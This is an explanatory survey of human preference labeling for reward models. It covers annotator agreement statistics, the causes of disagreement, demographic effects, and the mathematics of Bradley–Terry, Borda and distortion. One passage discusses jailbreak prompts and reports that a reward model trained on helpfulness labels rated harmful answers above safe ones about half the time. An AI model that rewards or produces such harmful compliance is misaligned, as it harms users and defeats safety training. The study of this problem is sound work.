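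Judging complex professional work as a whole can be more accurate and faster than scoring it against separate criteria. Yang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write legal documents at three intended levels of quality for 30 BigLaw Bench tasks. Experienced lawyers scored some with the experts' rubrics and compared others in pairs. In direct comparisons, lawyers chose the document intended to be better 66.9% of the time, while rubric scores ranked it higher 54.2% of the time, barely above chance. The comparisons also took less than half as long. The rubrics may have separated the documents poorly because the weaker ones still contained most of the listed points and had flaws the rubrics didn't cover. The result might have been different if the weaker documents had left out important points.

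Splitting therefore works best when someone can check each part separately and a clear rule connects the parts to the verdict, as in the TikTok study. It is riskier when quality depends on how the parts fit together, or when people disagree about which parts matter more. In those cases, the same annotator should grade all the criteria and also choose the better response overall. This choice takes little time once the annotator has read both responses. It provides data for fitting the weights and shows which responses people reject even though they score well on every criterion.

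## How often annotators disagree, and why

In 2022, annotators for OpenAI's InstructGPT agreed with each other about 73% of the time, while Anthropic's researchers agreed with their annotators about 63% of the time. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic called their own figure poor compared with OpenAI's, though the two figures measure agreement between different pairs of people.

More recent figures are even harder to compare. *RMB* (2024), a test for reward models, uses labels from university students. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five people judged how attractive images were. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes about 40,000 comparisons that the chipmaker NVIDIA commissioned from two labeling companies.

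| Project | Who agreed with whom | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Annotators with each other | 73% |
| Anthropic | Researchers with annotators | 63% |
| *RMB*, helpfulness | Annotators with each other | 70% |
| *RMB*, harmlessness | Annotators with each other | 86% |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | The same people, three days apart | 68% |
| *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* | At least four of five annotators | 66% |
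| *HelpSteer3-Preference* | The three closest annotators out of three to five | weighted kappa of 0.89 |

### Why the figures aren't comparable

Some comparisons are easier than others. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI paper, reports agreement ranging from about 65%, when the least proficient annotators chose between two summaries by the same model, to about 85%, when the most proficient compared a basic model's summary with a reference summary. A project can therefore raise its agreement by picking responses that differ more in quality.

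Agreement also depends on what annotators are judging, but not in a predictable way. The students who annotated for *RMB* agreed far more about harm than about helpfulness, while the annotators for *Safe RLHF* agreed slightly less about safety than about helpfulness. *RMB* gave its students a list of features to look for in each response, which may have made them more likely to reach the same verdict.

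Agreement also depends on how many answers annotators can choose from. When the five image judges rated single images from 1 to 5, at least four of them gave the same score only 23% of the time. When the researchers converted those same ratings into comparisons (A wins, B wins or a tie), at least four of the five agreed 53% of the time.

Correcting for chance doesn't solve the problem. In *PairPref* (2026), two annotators gave the same answer to one question 97.75% of the time and still got a kappa of −0.01, because nearly all their answers fell into one category. NVIDIA's figure is a *weighted* kappa, which penalizes each disagreement by the square of its size. Suppose one annotator's scores are spread evenly from 1 to 4, and another's are always exactly one point higher. Their squared difference is always 1, and by chance it would average 3.5, so

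$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{1}{3.5} \approx 0.71$$

They never once give the same score, yet 0.71 looks like solid agreement.

Measured agreement depends most on which labels researchers discard beforehand. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports this effect for an earlier NVIDIA dataset. Weighted kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.47 to 0.71 after the researchers clarified the guidelines, removed annotators who often disagreed with others and kept only the three closest scores for each response. It reached 0.79 once they dropped responses on which even those three scores were far apart. By the end, they and their supplier had excluded about half of all annotations.

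Keeping only the closest three labels can make annotators seem to agree more than they do. If five people toss coins to choose between A and B, at least three of them must match, so the closest three will always be unanimous. NVIDIA's filter is less extreme, because its annotators used finer scales and many items had only three annotators. But when Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) restored HelpSteer2's discarded labels in *Diverging Preferences*, they found a weighted kappa of 0.39 for which response annotators preferred.

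### What annotators disagree about

Zhang and colleagues studied the causes of the disagreements that such filters remove. They used the individual labels from HelpSteer2, which has 12,000 pairs of responses with three to five annotators each, and MultiPref, which has 10,000 pairs with four annotators each. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs diverged, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2. In 11% and 15% of all pairs, some annotators strongly preferred one response while others strongly preferred the other.

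The researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and came up with ten causes of disagreement, grouped into four classes. Three of the researchers then classified 50 new pairs from each dataset. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Prompt has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
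| Style | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False or garbled content in a response | 14% | 24% |

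Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than 75% of the disagreements involve things like length, complexity and unclear prompts, and that most reflect individual taste rather than annotators' mistakes. For example, when one user asked whether gold or silver makes a better gift, annotators had to choose between 356 words of advice and 53. When another user told the model to pretend to be a database server, one response described what such a server is like, and the other responded as if it were one.

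The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it appears in the table. Nobody asked the annotators why they chose as they did. Nearly any two responses differ in length, and the researchers didn't check how often length differed in pairs where all the annotators agreed. The researchers also agreed only moderately with each other about the causes, with a kappa of 0.59 for one dataset and 0.58 for the other. The zeros for HelpSteer2 probably reflect its choice of material, since its annotators were told to flag unsafe content, whereas MultiPref includes prompts meant to provoke harmful answers.

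Indecision could also explain many of the splits. The results of the three-day retest were consistent with people picking their favorite four times out of five. Four such people who all favored the same response would still split 59% of the time. MultiPref's 39% leaves out the mildest splits, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but a split rate like that doesn't prove that people want different things. De Langis and colleagues found more disagreement among annotators who went back and forth between the two responses at least twice, which looks more like hesitation than firm preference.

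### What reward models make of a split

When annotators split evenly, whatever the reason, a reward model should give both responses about the same score. For each dataset, Zhang and colleagues trained some reward models on one combined label per pair and others on every individual label, then tested them all on 500 new pairs.

When annotators agreed on which of two responses was better, the scores from one model trained on HelpSteer2's combined scores differed by 1.57 points on average. When annotators strongly preferred opposite responses, the model's scores still differed by 1.34 points. They differed by 0.86 points when most annotators considered the pair a tie.

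The researchers then used small score gaps to predict which pairs had strongly split the annotators. On their measure, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The Bradley–Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing, and training them on every individual label made little difference. Two larger published reward models scored 0.49 and 0.40. Part of the difficulty is that a small gap can mean the annotators were indifferent as well as that they were divided. A model that predicted a spread of scores for each response, rather than a single number, did better but was still far from reliable, scoring 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. It predicted individual choices just as well as the others.

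An AI judge was no more sensitive to disagreement. It declared a winner in 74% of MultiPref's diverging pairs and in 73% of the pairs on which people agreed. Picking a winner when people disagree can penalize a developer who deliberately chose a cautious policy. Zhang and colleagues examined the 50 prompts their method ranked as most divisive in WildBench, a test that uses AI judges. In 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and the judge always preferred a model that complied.

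### Whether disagreement depends on who is asked

It matters which annotators a company hires, because indecision is not the only reason they disagree. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including samples matched to census data in Britain and the United States. Participants talked to chatbots about subjects they chose, many of them moral or political, and scored the responses.

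Identity had some influence on what people talked about. Of the links tested between identity and topic, 11% were statistically significant at a level where chance alone would produce about 1%. Usually only one person rated each exact prompt, but some people asked nearly the same thing. For example, seven religious and seven nonreligious participants asked whether God exists. People who gave near-identical prompts still preferred different responses.

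The models' popularity also varied by region. One of the 21 models dropped seven places in Asia, and another climbed seven in Africa. Some of that variation is noise, because the order of the top ten also changed between random samples of 100 people. People within a single country also disagreed considerably. In the American sample, people who saw the most popular model alongside three others chose it first only 45% of the time.

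In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) found that people's preferences among models varied more by age than by ethnicity or politics. They work for Prolific, which sells access to research participants and benefits if developers care who those participants are. Their 23,404 participants in Britain and the United States each talked to two models side by side. Among 28 models, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans under 35 and fifth among those aged 55 and over.

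Participants chose their own topics here as well, so older and younger people may have been judging different kinds of conversation. Many of the lower-ranked models were also nearly tied, so a small change in opinion could move a model two or three places. People called a tie 10% of the time when choosing the overall winner, but 65% of the time when choosing which model was more trustworthy, ethical and safe, probably because an ordinary chat seldom tests a model's ethics.

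Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, instead had every annotator judge the safety of the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. They recruited 123 Americans, aiming for a balance of race and age, and removed 19 for careless work. That left 104 judgments of each conversation, compared with three to five in most projects. Racial groups differed in how much their members agreed with one another, but the ranking of the groups depended on the measure. Latino annotators agreed most on a standard reliability score, while White annotators agreed most when the researchers counted how many people gave the most popular answer.

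The annotators disagreed more with Google's own safety experts, who also write the rating guidelines. The expert label differed from the majority of annotators' on 34% of conversations. In nearly all of those, the expert called the conversation unsafe while most annotators considered it safe.

Averaging across annotators can hide a small group's views. *AltRA-Test* (2026) used the same conversations to check whether AI judges preserve the agreement among human annotators. Four models passed when the researchers pooled all the annotators, but only Gemma-3-12B passed in each of the 13 demographic groups. GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed among Latino annotators. Only 22 Latino annotators took part, and their unusually high agreement with one another may make it harder for any outside judge to match them.

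### Differences within groups

For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four responses to each. Three of the responses expressed different values, such as a religious outlook, a secular one and something in between. In all five countries, most people's choices averaged near the middle, but many leaned clearly in each direction.

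Chance must explain some of this spread, because each person saw only about seven prompts on each of the two main value dimensions. If people chose at random among three responses, about a quarter of them would score more than 0.2 from the midpoint of a 0-to-1 scale. The result for AI models is more reliable. In English, all 21 models tested leaned toward secular values and self-expression, and their responses matched only 41% of people's preferences.

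Agreement rates also depend on which responses annotators see, because annotators can't disagree about values if every response reflects the same ones. When a model wrote four responses in the usual way, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time. When the researchers asked for four responses "that represent diverse values", the figure rose to 60%. They used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can measure disagreement on everyday questions as well as on safety.

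Even when two groups clearly differ, people within each group can disagree nearly as often as people from different groups. Suppose 65% of younger people and 45% of older people prefer response A, and the groups are the same size. Two younger people would agree 54.5% of the time, and a younger and an older person 48.5% of the time. Age would account for only 4% of the variation in their choices. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) suggests that individual preferences may matter more than group membership in some datasets, and finds that the relevant groups differ between datasets. Hiring one annotator from each group would therefore miss much of the range of opinion.

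### Error, ambiguity or plurality

NVIDIA's researchers treat most disagreement as error when they filter their data, although they acknowledge that some of it is a matter of taste. They argue that noisy labels make it harder for a reward model to learn what earns a high score. They trained the same base model on HelpSteer2 and on its predecessor, which had only one annotator per response. The model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8% on a standard test of reward models, and the one trained on its predecessor scored 66.1%. HelpSteer2 also had better responses to learn from, so filtering doesn't explain the whole gap. The test also assumes that every question has one right answer.

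In OpenAI's summarization project, taking the majority of three labels raised annotators' agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, so some of the disagreement was noise. But leaving out the annotators who agreed least with others did not help.

Others see disagreement as information about the question. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) traces how this view developed among language researchers. In one of its examples, 100 people read that technological advances come in waves and judged whether it follows that advances in *electronics* do too. Eighty-two said yes, 17 were neutral and one saw a contradiction. The 17 may have answered carefully, because what is true of technology in general may not be true of electronics.

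Xu and colleagues go further. They argue that preference data should preserve the variety of human values as a *Selbstzweck*, a German term they take from Kant meaning an end in itself, and not just because it might improve a model. They don't want to preserve disagreement caused by slips, misread instructions or interface faults. They recommend that developers recruit annotators as carefully as pollsters recruit respondents, and publish each person's labels instead of a single consensus.

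One prompt in *Diverging Preferences* asks for ideas for a video game in which the player overthrows the US government. One response engages with the idea and the other refuses. Suppose three of five annotators prefer the first response and two prefer the refusal.

| View of disagreement | What the two dissenting labels mean | What happens to them |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Two people misapplied the guidelines, or the guidelines don't cover fiction | The project clarifies the rule, then overrules or discards the two labels |
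| Information about ambiguity | The request may be unclear, or it may be a borderline case | The project keeps the 60–40 split and looks for what was unclear |
| Plurality | Some people object to such a game, and they are entitled to | The project keeps both positions, records who holds them and checks whether the panel resembles the users |

Under NVIDIA's rule for HelpSteer3, if the three annotators had called the first response "better" and the other two had called the refusal "better", the filter would keep the three matching labels and delete the other two. The dataset would show unanimous agreement. A reward model trained on all five labels would learn a gap of about 0.4 in favor of engaging. Even with both positions preserved, someone still has to decide what the chatbot should tell the next person who asks.

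Five votes are also weak evidence for any of these interpretations. If 80% of the public preferred the first response, a panel of five would still split three to two, one way or the other, about a quarter of the time. Xu and colleagues sensibly distinguish errors from legitimate differences, but the two look identical in a list of labels. Aroyo and colleagues, who also want to preserve diverse views, say that separating them needs more work. One way to start would be to show the pair again to the same five people a week later and ask for their reasons. If the two who chose the refusal change their choice, they were probably undecided. If they choose it again and can explain why, the case for keeping their labels is much stronger.

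## What cannot be learned from one comparison per person

Asking people the same question twice can show whether they were undecided and how strongly they feel. A developer needs to know how strongly people feel to build a model that benefits them most on average. Most preference datasets have one answer per person for each comparison, often with no record of who gave it. Even with more annotators, such data can't reliably show which response has the higher *average utility*, meaning its average value to people, taking into account how strongly each person cares.

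### Two populations with the same win rate

Suppose each response is worth between 0 and 1 to each person, and people choose between responses by the Bradley–Terry formula. The difference in worth is multiplied by a number β, and a higher β means that choices follow preferences more reliably. With β = 5, someone who prefers A to B by 0.5 picks A 92.4% of the time, and someone who prefers it by the maximum of 1 picks it 99.3% of the time.

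In a divided population, 60% of people prefer A by 0.5 and 40% prefer B by 1. B is better on average, by 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.1. But A wins most comparisons:

$$0.6 \times 0.924 + 0.4 \times 0.007 \approx 0.557$$

In a uniform population, everybody prefers A by about 0.046, and A again wins 55.7% of comparisons. A reward model trained on either population gives A a lead of 0.23, although B should lead in the divided one. Adding more annotators would make the 55.7% estimate more precise but wouldn't show which population produced it.

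A second question separates the two populations, provided people answer it independently of the first.

| | Divided population | Uniform population |
|---|---|---|
| Better response on average | B, by 0.1 | A, by 0.046 |
| Choose A when asked once | 55.7% | 55.7% |
| Choose A both times | 51% | 31% |
| Choose B both times | 40% | 20% |
| Change their answer | 9% | 49% |

One answer per person isn't enough to determine average utility because the logistic curve is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. As a person's preference for A grows from 0 to 0.5, the chance of choosing A rises by 42 percentage points, but a further increase to 1 adds only 7. A strong supporter of B therefore affects the win rate little more than a moderate supporter of A, despite caring twice as much. If the curve were a straight line, the win rate would give the average utility exactly. Instead, when B's supporters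 make up between 33% and 46% of this population, A wins most comparisons even though B has the higher average utility.

More consistent annotators make the problem worse. If everyone always picked their favorite, A would win 60% of comparisons no matter how much the other 40% cared. These labels reflect how strongly people feel only because people sometimes waver.

The same information is missing when a developer compares whole models. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) considers two models and two prompts, where each model gives the better response to one of the prompts. Labels that record only which response is better can't show which model people would rather have, because they don't show which prompt matters more. One prompt might ask for a pancake recipe, while the other might ask whether two medicines are safe together.

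### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but isn't in the reward model's input. Examples include the annotator's identity, the day of the week, and whether the annotator was judging helpfulness or harmlessness.

For example, a chatbot might advise high school students on college admissions. If most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid program for low-income students, the reward model learns to score answers higher when they leave it out. This saves most users a moment's reading, but some low-income students may never learn how they could afford college.

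What the reward model learns instead of average utility is the Borda count, the share of comparisons a response wins against the alternatives:

$$\text{Borda count of } a = \text{average over alternatives } b \text{ of } P(a \text{ beats } b)$$

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that if the compared pairs are random and the data unlimited, the reward model ranks responses exactly by their Borda count. A known weakness of this old voting rule is that voters can gain by misreporting their views. An annotator can sometimes help a favorite response by voting against its closest rival, even in comparisons where they think the rival is better.

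The Borda ranking can differ from the ranking by average utility even when most labels in every pair favor the response with higher average utility. But the two rankings often agree, as they do when people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same pattern for every response, which fairly describes many small differences in taste. The Pell Grant case breaks this condition because one piece of information matters a great deal to a few people and hardly at all to the rest. Giving strong feelings more weight is also not always wise. The same paper warns that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

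The researchers also tested the effect of hidden context with Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness labels. They used jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A reward model trained on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer higher than the safe one 52% of the time, compared with 4% for one trained on the harmlessness labels and 25% for one trained on both.

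They then trained a model to predict a range of scores for each response and ranked responses by the bottom of the range. This reduced the 25% to 13%, while accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons fell only from 68% to 66%. The method can flag responses that are good by one standard and terrible by another. But it assumes that scores vary independently from one response to the next, and it couldn't distinguish the divided population from the uniform one.

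### What anonymous labels rule out

Siththaranjan and colleagues' impossibility proof concerns people who always choose their favorite. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extended it to people whose choices are partly random, for any smooth rule connecting preferences to choices. With at least two responses and two kinds of people, no method is guaranteed to learn the ranking by average utility from labels that don't identify the annotators. According to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), Zhao and Xia proved a related result in 2019, that comparisons aren't in general enough to determine which mixture of Bradley–Terry populations produced them.

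One of Shirali and colleagues' examples concerns the length of a summary. Three equally large groups value the options as follows.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Group 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Group 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Average** | **1.33** | **1** | **1.33** |

The medium option is worst on average, yet it has the highest Borda count. Groups 1 and 2 each love a different extreme. When medium is compared with either extreme, only the group that loves that extreme votes for it, while the other group and group 3 vote for medium.

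Medium summaries win only 50.3% of their comparisons here, so a trained model would barely favor them. With equal starting probabilities and a penalty weight of 1, the best policy would write short, medium and long summaries 37%, 26% and 37% of the time, while DPO would write each almost exactly a third of the time. But if people always chose the summary they liked better, medium would win two-thirds of its comparisons, and training would push the model strongly toward summaries that nobody especially likes.

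The Borda count also depends on which responses the developer compares. In another of the paper's examples, with two groups and three responses, raising one response's share of the samples from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. This reversal occurs without any change in people's preferences, and even unlimited data wouldn't prevent it.

A little information about annotators helps a good deal. Shirali and colleagues showed how to improve DPO using pairs of labels from the same person, without knowing who that person is. They train a second model to predict how likely one person is to give two particular answers. The people don't have to answer the same question twice, because the model can generalize from pairs of different questions and estimate what would happen if they did. The spread in people's chances of choosing A is then

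$$\text{variance} = P(A \text{ both times}) - P(A \text{ once})^2$$

For the divided population this is 0.512 − 0.557² ≈ 0.20, and for the uniform one it is zero. The method uses this number to correct for the bend in the logistic curve. The correction leaves A ahead by 0.046 in the uniform population and puts B ahead by 0.26 in the divided one, where B's true lead is 0.1. The correction is approximate, and it gets less accurate as people differ more.

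A developer could go further and have somebody from every group label every comparison. One way to learn from such data is to keep only the unanimous verdicts. A panel from the divided population might have three people who moderately prefer A and two who strongly prefer B. When all five agree, they choose B about 12 times as often as A, because three people with moderate preferences are more likely to all choose against them than two people with strong preferences are. The method gives the right answer, but this panel would be unanimous only about once in 2,100 comparisons.

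Methods like DPO train the language model directly. Shirali and colleagues proved that with more than three groups, any such method that is sure to reach the right policy has to ignore every comparison on which the groups disagree. Developers who know which group each person belongs to can use those comparisons by training a separate reward model for each group and averaging the scores.

### How much can go wrong

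Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the possible damage by a method's *distortion*, which is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that people could get as little as half the average utility that was achievable.

With one comparison per person and many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

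$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

This is roughly β/2, or 2.5 when β = 5. The proof uses a population in which every response looks equally good. Suppose 2.5% of people value one special response at 1 and everything else at 0, while the others value the special response at 0 and everything else at 0.01. Every response then wins half its comparisons, because the few people who strongly prefer the special response balance the many who slightly prefer the others. The special response is worth 0.025 on average and the others about 0.010. The labels don't distinguish the special response, so a method can only guess which one it is, and with hundreds of responses it will nearly always guess wrong.

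Even if each person makes two or more comparisons, the same limit holds for any method that gives a response no more than an equal share of the probability when it loses to every other response head to head. RLHF meets this condition when nothing keeps the model close to its starting point, and so do most sensible voting rules. A method that looks for patterns in each person's answers could escape the limit.

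Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee. It searches for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat in more than half of comparisons, and does so without scoring responses. The table compares its worst case with that of RLHF and DPO, which behave identically in this analysis.

| Method | Distortion for large β | At β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible with one comparison per person | about β/2 | 2.5 |
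| Nash learning | about β/2 | 2.5 |
| RLHF and DPO, free to move any distance from the starting model | between about β and β²/4 | between 2.5 and 6.4 |
| RLHF and DPO, kept close to the starting model | at least exponential in β | – |

The exponential growth in the last row comes from a mismatch between the responses people compared and those the model can write. Suppose 97% of people value response *a* at 0.2, *b* at 0 and *c* at 1, and the other 3% want only *b*. Nearly all the comparisons involve *c*. Against it, *a* wins 3.2% of the time and *b* wins 3.6%, because the people who want *b* almost always choose it. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) shows that when no set of scores fits the labels exactly, training finds the scores that come closest overall. The rare direct comparisons between *a* and *b* therefore have little effect, and *b* gets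 the higher score. If the starting model almost never writes *c* and the trained model has to stay close to it, training will favor *b*, worth 0.03 on average, over *a*, worth 0.19.

RLHF's distortion can be unlimited if the developer picks the two responses in each pair in a correlated way. Gölz and colleagues left open the more natural case, in which the compared responses come from the starting model. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) cites a later paper co-written by Haghtalab, *Distortion of AI alignment revisited: RLHF is a decent utilitarian aligner*. RLHF may therefore compare better with Nash learning under realistic conditions than the table suggests.

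### Ordinary data

Distortion describes the worst possible population, and because it is a ratio, it can make small losses look large. In the example with the devoted 2.5%, the loss from choosing the wrong response is 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1. The bounds also depend on β, which nobody has measured for preference labeling. Gölz and colleagues suggest 4.6, assuming that someone comparing the best and worst possible responses would pick the worst 1% of the time. At that value, Nash learning has a distortion of about 2.34, which they consider reasonable for a worst case.

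The standard methods do better on more ordinary data. Shirali and colleagues took 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys and estimated how much each political group liked each answer. They checked whether the Borda ranking would change if the answers appeared in comparisons more or less often. The ranking could change for only 20% of the questions, and the top answer could change for 9%. One of these questions asked how likely people were to consider an electric car, and the Borda count favored an answer that was only the second or third choice of every political group.

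They also trained reward models on conversations labeled by three simulated groups, one preferring long text, one short and one medium-length. An ordinary reward model trained on anonymous labels agreed with the groups' average preference in 89.6% of test cases. Training on labels that all three groups agreed on raised this to 93.9%. For DPO the figures were 67.4% and 71.7%, so most of its errors in this test were caused by something other than anonymous labels.

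*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) found something similar with a panel of simulated people. Standard RLHF disagreed with the population's true preferences 12% of the time. A small change to the training loss, which rewards the model only for predicting the winner, not for matching the win rate, reduced this to 8%. The method needs people's differences to be roughly symmetric around the average. In the divided population they are lopsided, so the method would choose A, as the other methods do.

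All these tests use simulated annotators or estimated preferences. Nobody knows how often real preference data lead to the wrong response, and this can't be checked with only one anonymous label per comparison.

### How many times to ask

If one comparison per person is too few, the obvious remedy is to ask each person for more. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) worked out how many are needed. They studied leaderboards that rank AI models by users' votes, but the mathematics also applies to ranking responses.

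Two answers from each person are enough to separate the divided population from the uniform one, but not from every other population. Suppose that in another population, 51.5% of people prefer A by 1 and 48.5% prefer B by 0.45. Its members also choose A 55.7% of the time when asked once, and 51% choose it both times when asked twice. Because these numbers match the divided population's, Shirali and colleagues' correction would put B ahead, even though A is better on average by 0.3. A third question helps, because 51% of this population would choose A three times in a row, compared with 47% of the divided population.

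If $p$ is a person's chance of choosing A, asking everyone $d$ times reveals only the population averages of $p$, $p^2$ and so on up to $p^d$. Aiyer and Shao proved that for any $d$, two populations can match on all of these averages even though one prefers A on average and the other prefers B. As $d$ grows, however, this can happen only when the average preference is very slight, and the largest possible gap shrinks exponentially. The number of repeats needed therefore grows in proportion to log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest gap in average utility that a developer wants to detect.

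That many repeats are also enough, because a person's preference for A over B equals

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left[\frac{p-(1-p)}{1} + \frac{p^2-(1-p)^2}{2} + \frac{p^3-(1-p)^3}{3} + \dots\right]$$

The term $p^3$ is the chance that a person chooses A three times in a row, so three answers from each person are enough to estimate its average. Each additional answer per person adds another term, and the remainder shrinks exponentially.

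The more obvious approach, estimating each person's preference separately and averaging the results, needs far more repeats. Someone who prefers A by the maximum of 1 can't get an estimate above 1 but can easily get one below it, so strong preferences look weaker than they are. The number of repeats grows at least in proportion to 1/Δ², where Δ is the gap to detect. For a gap ten times smaller, this approach needs about 100 times as many repeats, while the better methods need only a fixed number more.

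The fixed number of answers needed from each person can be large, even though it grows only logarithmically. At β = 5, a method that cuts off the sum above would need 27 answers from each person before it put B ahead in the divided population. People who nearly always choose the same way have to answer many times before their rare lapses show how strongly they feel. Aiyer and Shao also have a method that draws the number of repeats at random for each person and gives extra weight to the rare long runs. In one set of simulations, it used between 1 and 2.24 answers per person on average, though a few people still had to answer many times. Even that may be a lot to ask of volunteers. By January 2024, the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena had collected 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each, and those were mostly about different prompts.

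All of this assumes that each answer is independent of the last. People remember what they chose, and many will repeat it to be consistent or to save time. If everybody did this, the second answer would add no information. If only some people do, the data become misleading, because someone with a weak preference who repeats an earlier choice looks the same as someone with a strong one. If about four in five members of the uniform population copied their first answer, 51% of that population would choose A both times, the same as in the divided population. Waiting a few days before repeating a question should help, as should mixing the repeats in with many other comparisons, but people may really change their minds in the meantime.

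Timing the first answer avoids the memory problem. People usually decide faster when they care more, and *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) proves that one choice and one response time from each anonymous person are enough to recover the average preference. The proof relies on the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a person gathers evidence for each option until it reaches a threshold. Under this model, the strong supporters of B in the divided population would decide in about 58% of the time that A's moderate supporters need, and everyone in the uniform population would take longer than either group.

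Their method worked on synthetic data and on a dataset of choices between smaller and larger rewards at different times. It is harder to apply to comparisons of long chatbot responses, because much of the time goes into reading, and people read at different speeds. The basic version also assumes that everyone needs the same amount of evidence before deciding, but a paid annotator with a quota may settle for less than a curious volunteer. Still, recording the time takes almost no effort, and Echenique and colleagues point out that standard preference datasets don't include it.

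### When annotators and topics go together

Another error arises when people with different tastes label different topics. Suppose doctors prefer a detailed answer to a short one 80% of the time and everyone else does 30% of the time, whatever the subject. Doctors label 90% of the medical questions and 10% of the cooking questions, and other people label the rest. Detailed answers then win 75% of the medical comparisons and 35% of the cooking comparisons.

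The reward model will learn to prefer detailed answers to medical questions, scoring the longer answer 1.1 higher, and brief answers to cooking questions, scoring the shorter one 0.6 higher. This difference comes from who rated each topic. If the company had assigned the questions at random to equal numbers of doctors and others, detailed answers would have won 55% of the time on both topics. As it is, a patient who asks about a prescription gets the answer a doctor would prefer to read.

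Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call this confounding in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025). In statistics, confounding occurs when a hidden cause affects two things and makes them look connected. It is especially likely when annotators write their own prompts, as many do, because their interests shape both what they ask and what they like.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured the effect with Anthropic's separate helpfulness and harmlessness conversations, along with artificial labels from Siththaranjan and colleagues that judge each kind of conversation by the opposite criterion. They varied how many of these mismatched labels went into training. They gave their reward models the criterion used for each label, but not the kind of conversation it came from. The table shows how often the models predicted new labels correctly, where guessing would score 50%.

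| Matched labels in training | Plain model, matched test cases | Plain model, mismatched test cases | Adjusted model, mismatched test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.9% | 60.0% | 63.7% |
| 90% | 64.2% | 55.9% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 64.1% | 54.9% | 53.5% |

When trained only on matched labels, both models did little better than guessing at how helpful a response to a harmful request was, or how harmful a response to an ordinary request was. A routine test wouldn't reveal this because it would also use matched cases, and the plain model scored higher on those after matched-only training than after fully mixed training. Training the adjusted model to ignore clues about the kind of conversation helped only when the training data included some mismatched labels.

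The scores are low throughout, and the mismatched labels were artificial, so the exact figures may not carry over to real annotators. But the adjusted model's improvement from 53.5% to 58.9% suggests that a company doesn't have to assign everything at random. It could leave most medical questions with doctors and send perhaps a tenth to other people, who would judge whether the answers are clear and kind, but not whether the dose is right. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also recommend asking annotators to explain their choices. If a doctor writes "I need the mechanism of action," the company can tell that the choice reflects what doctors need. A reward model trained only on the votes will treat that preference as a feature of good medical answers in general.

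## Combining the labels of several annotators

When several people judge the same comparison, or the dataset records who gave each label, a developer can see the disagreement and has to decide how to handle it. The simplest methods merge the labels before training. Others keep track of individual annotators or groups, which takes more data and computation.

### Majority votes and soft labels

The most familiar rule is the majority vote. If three of five annotators prefer response A, the dataset records only that A won. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) notes that many prominent projects deliberately record only the majority's choice and treat the minority's votes as noise.

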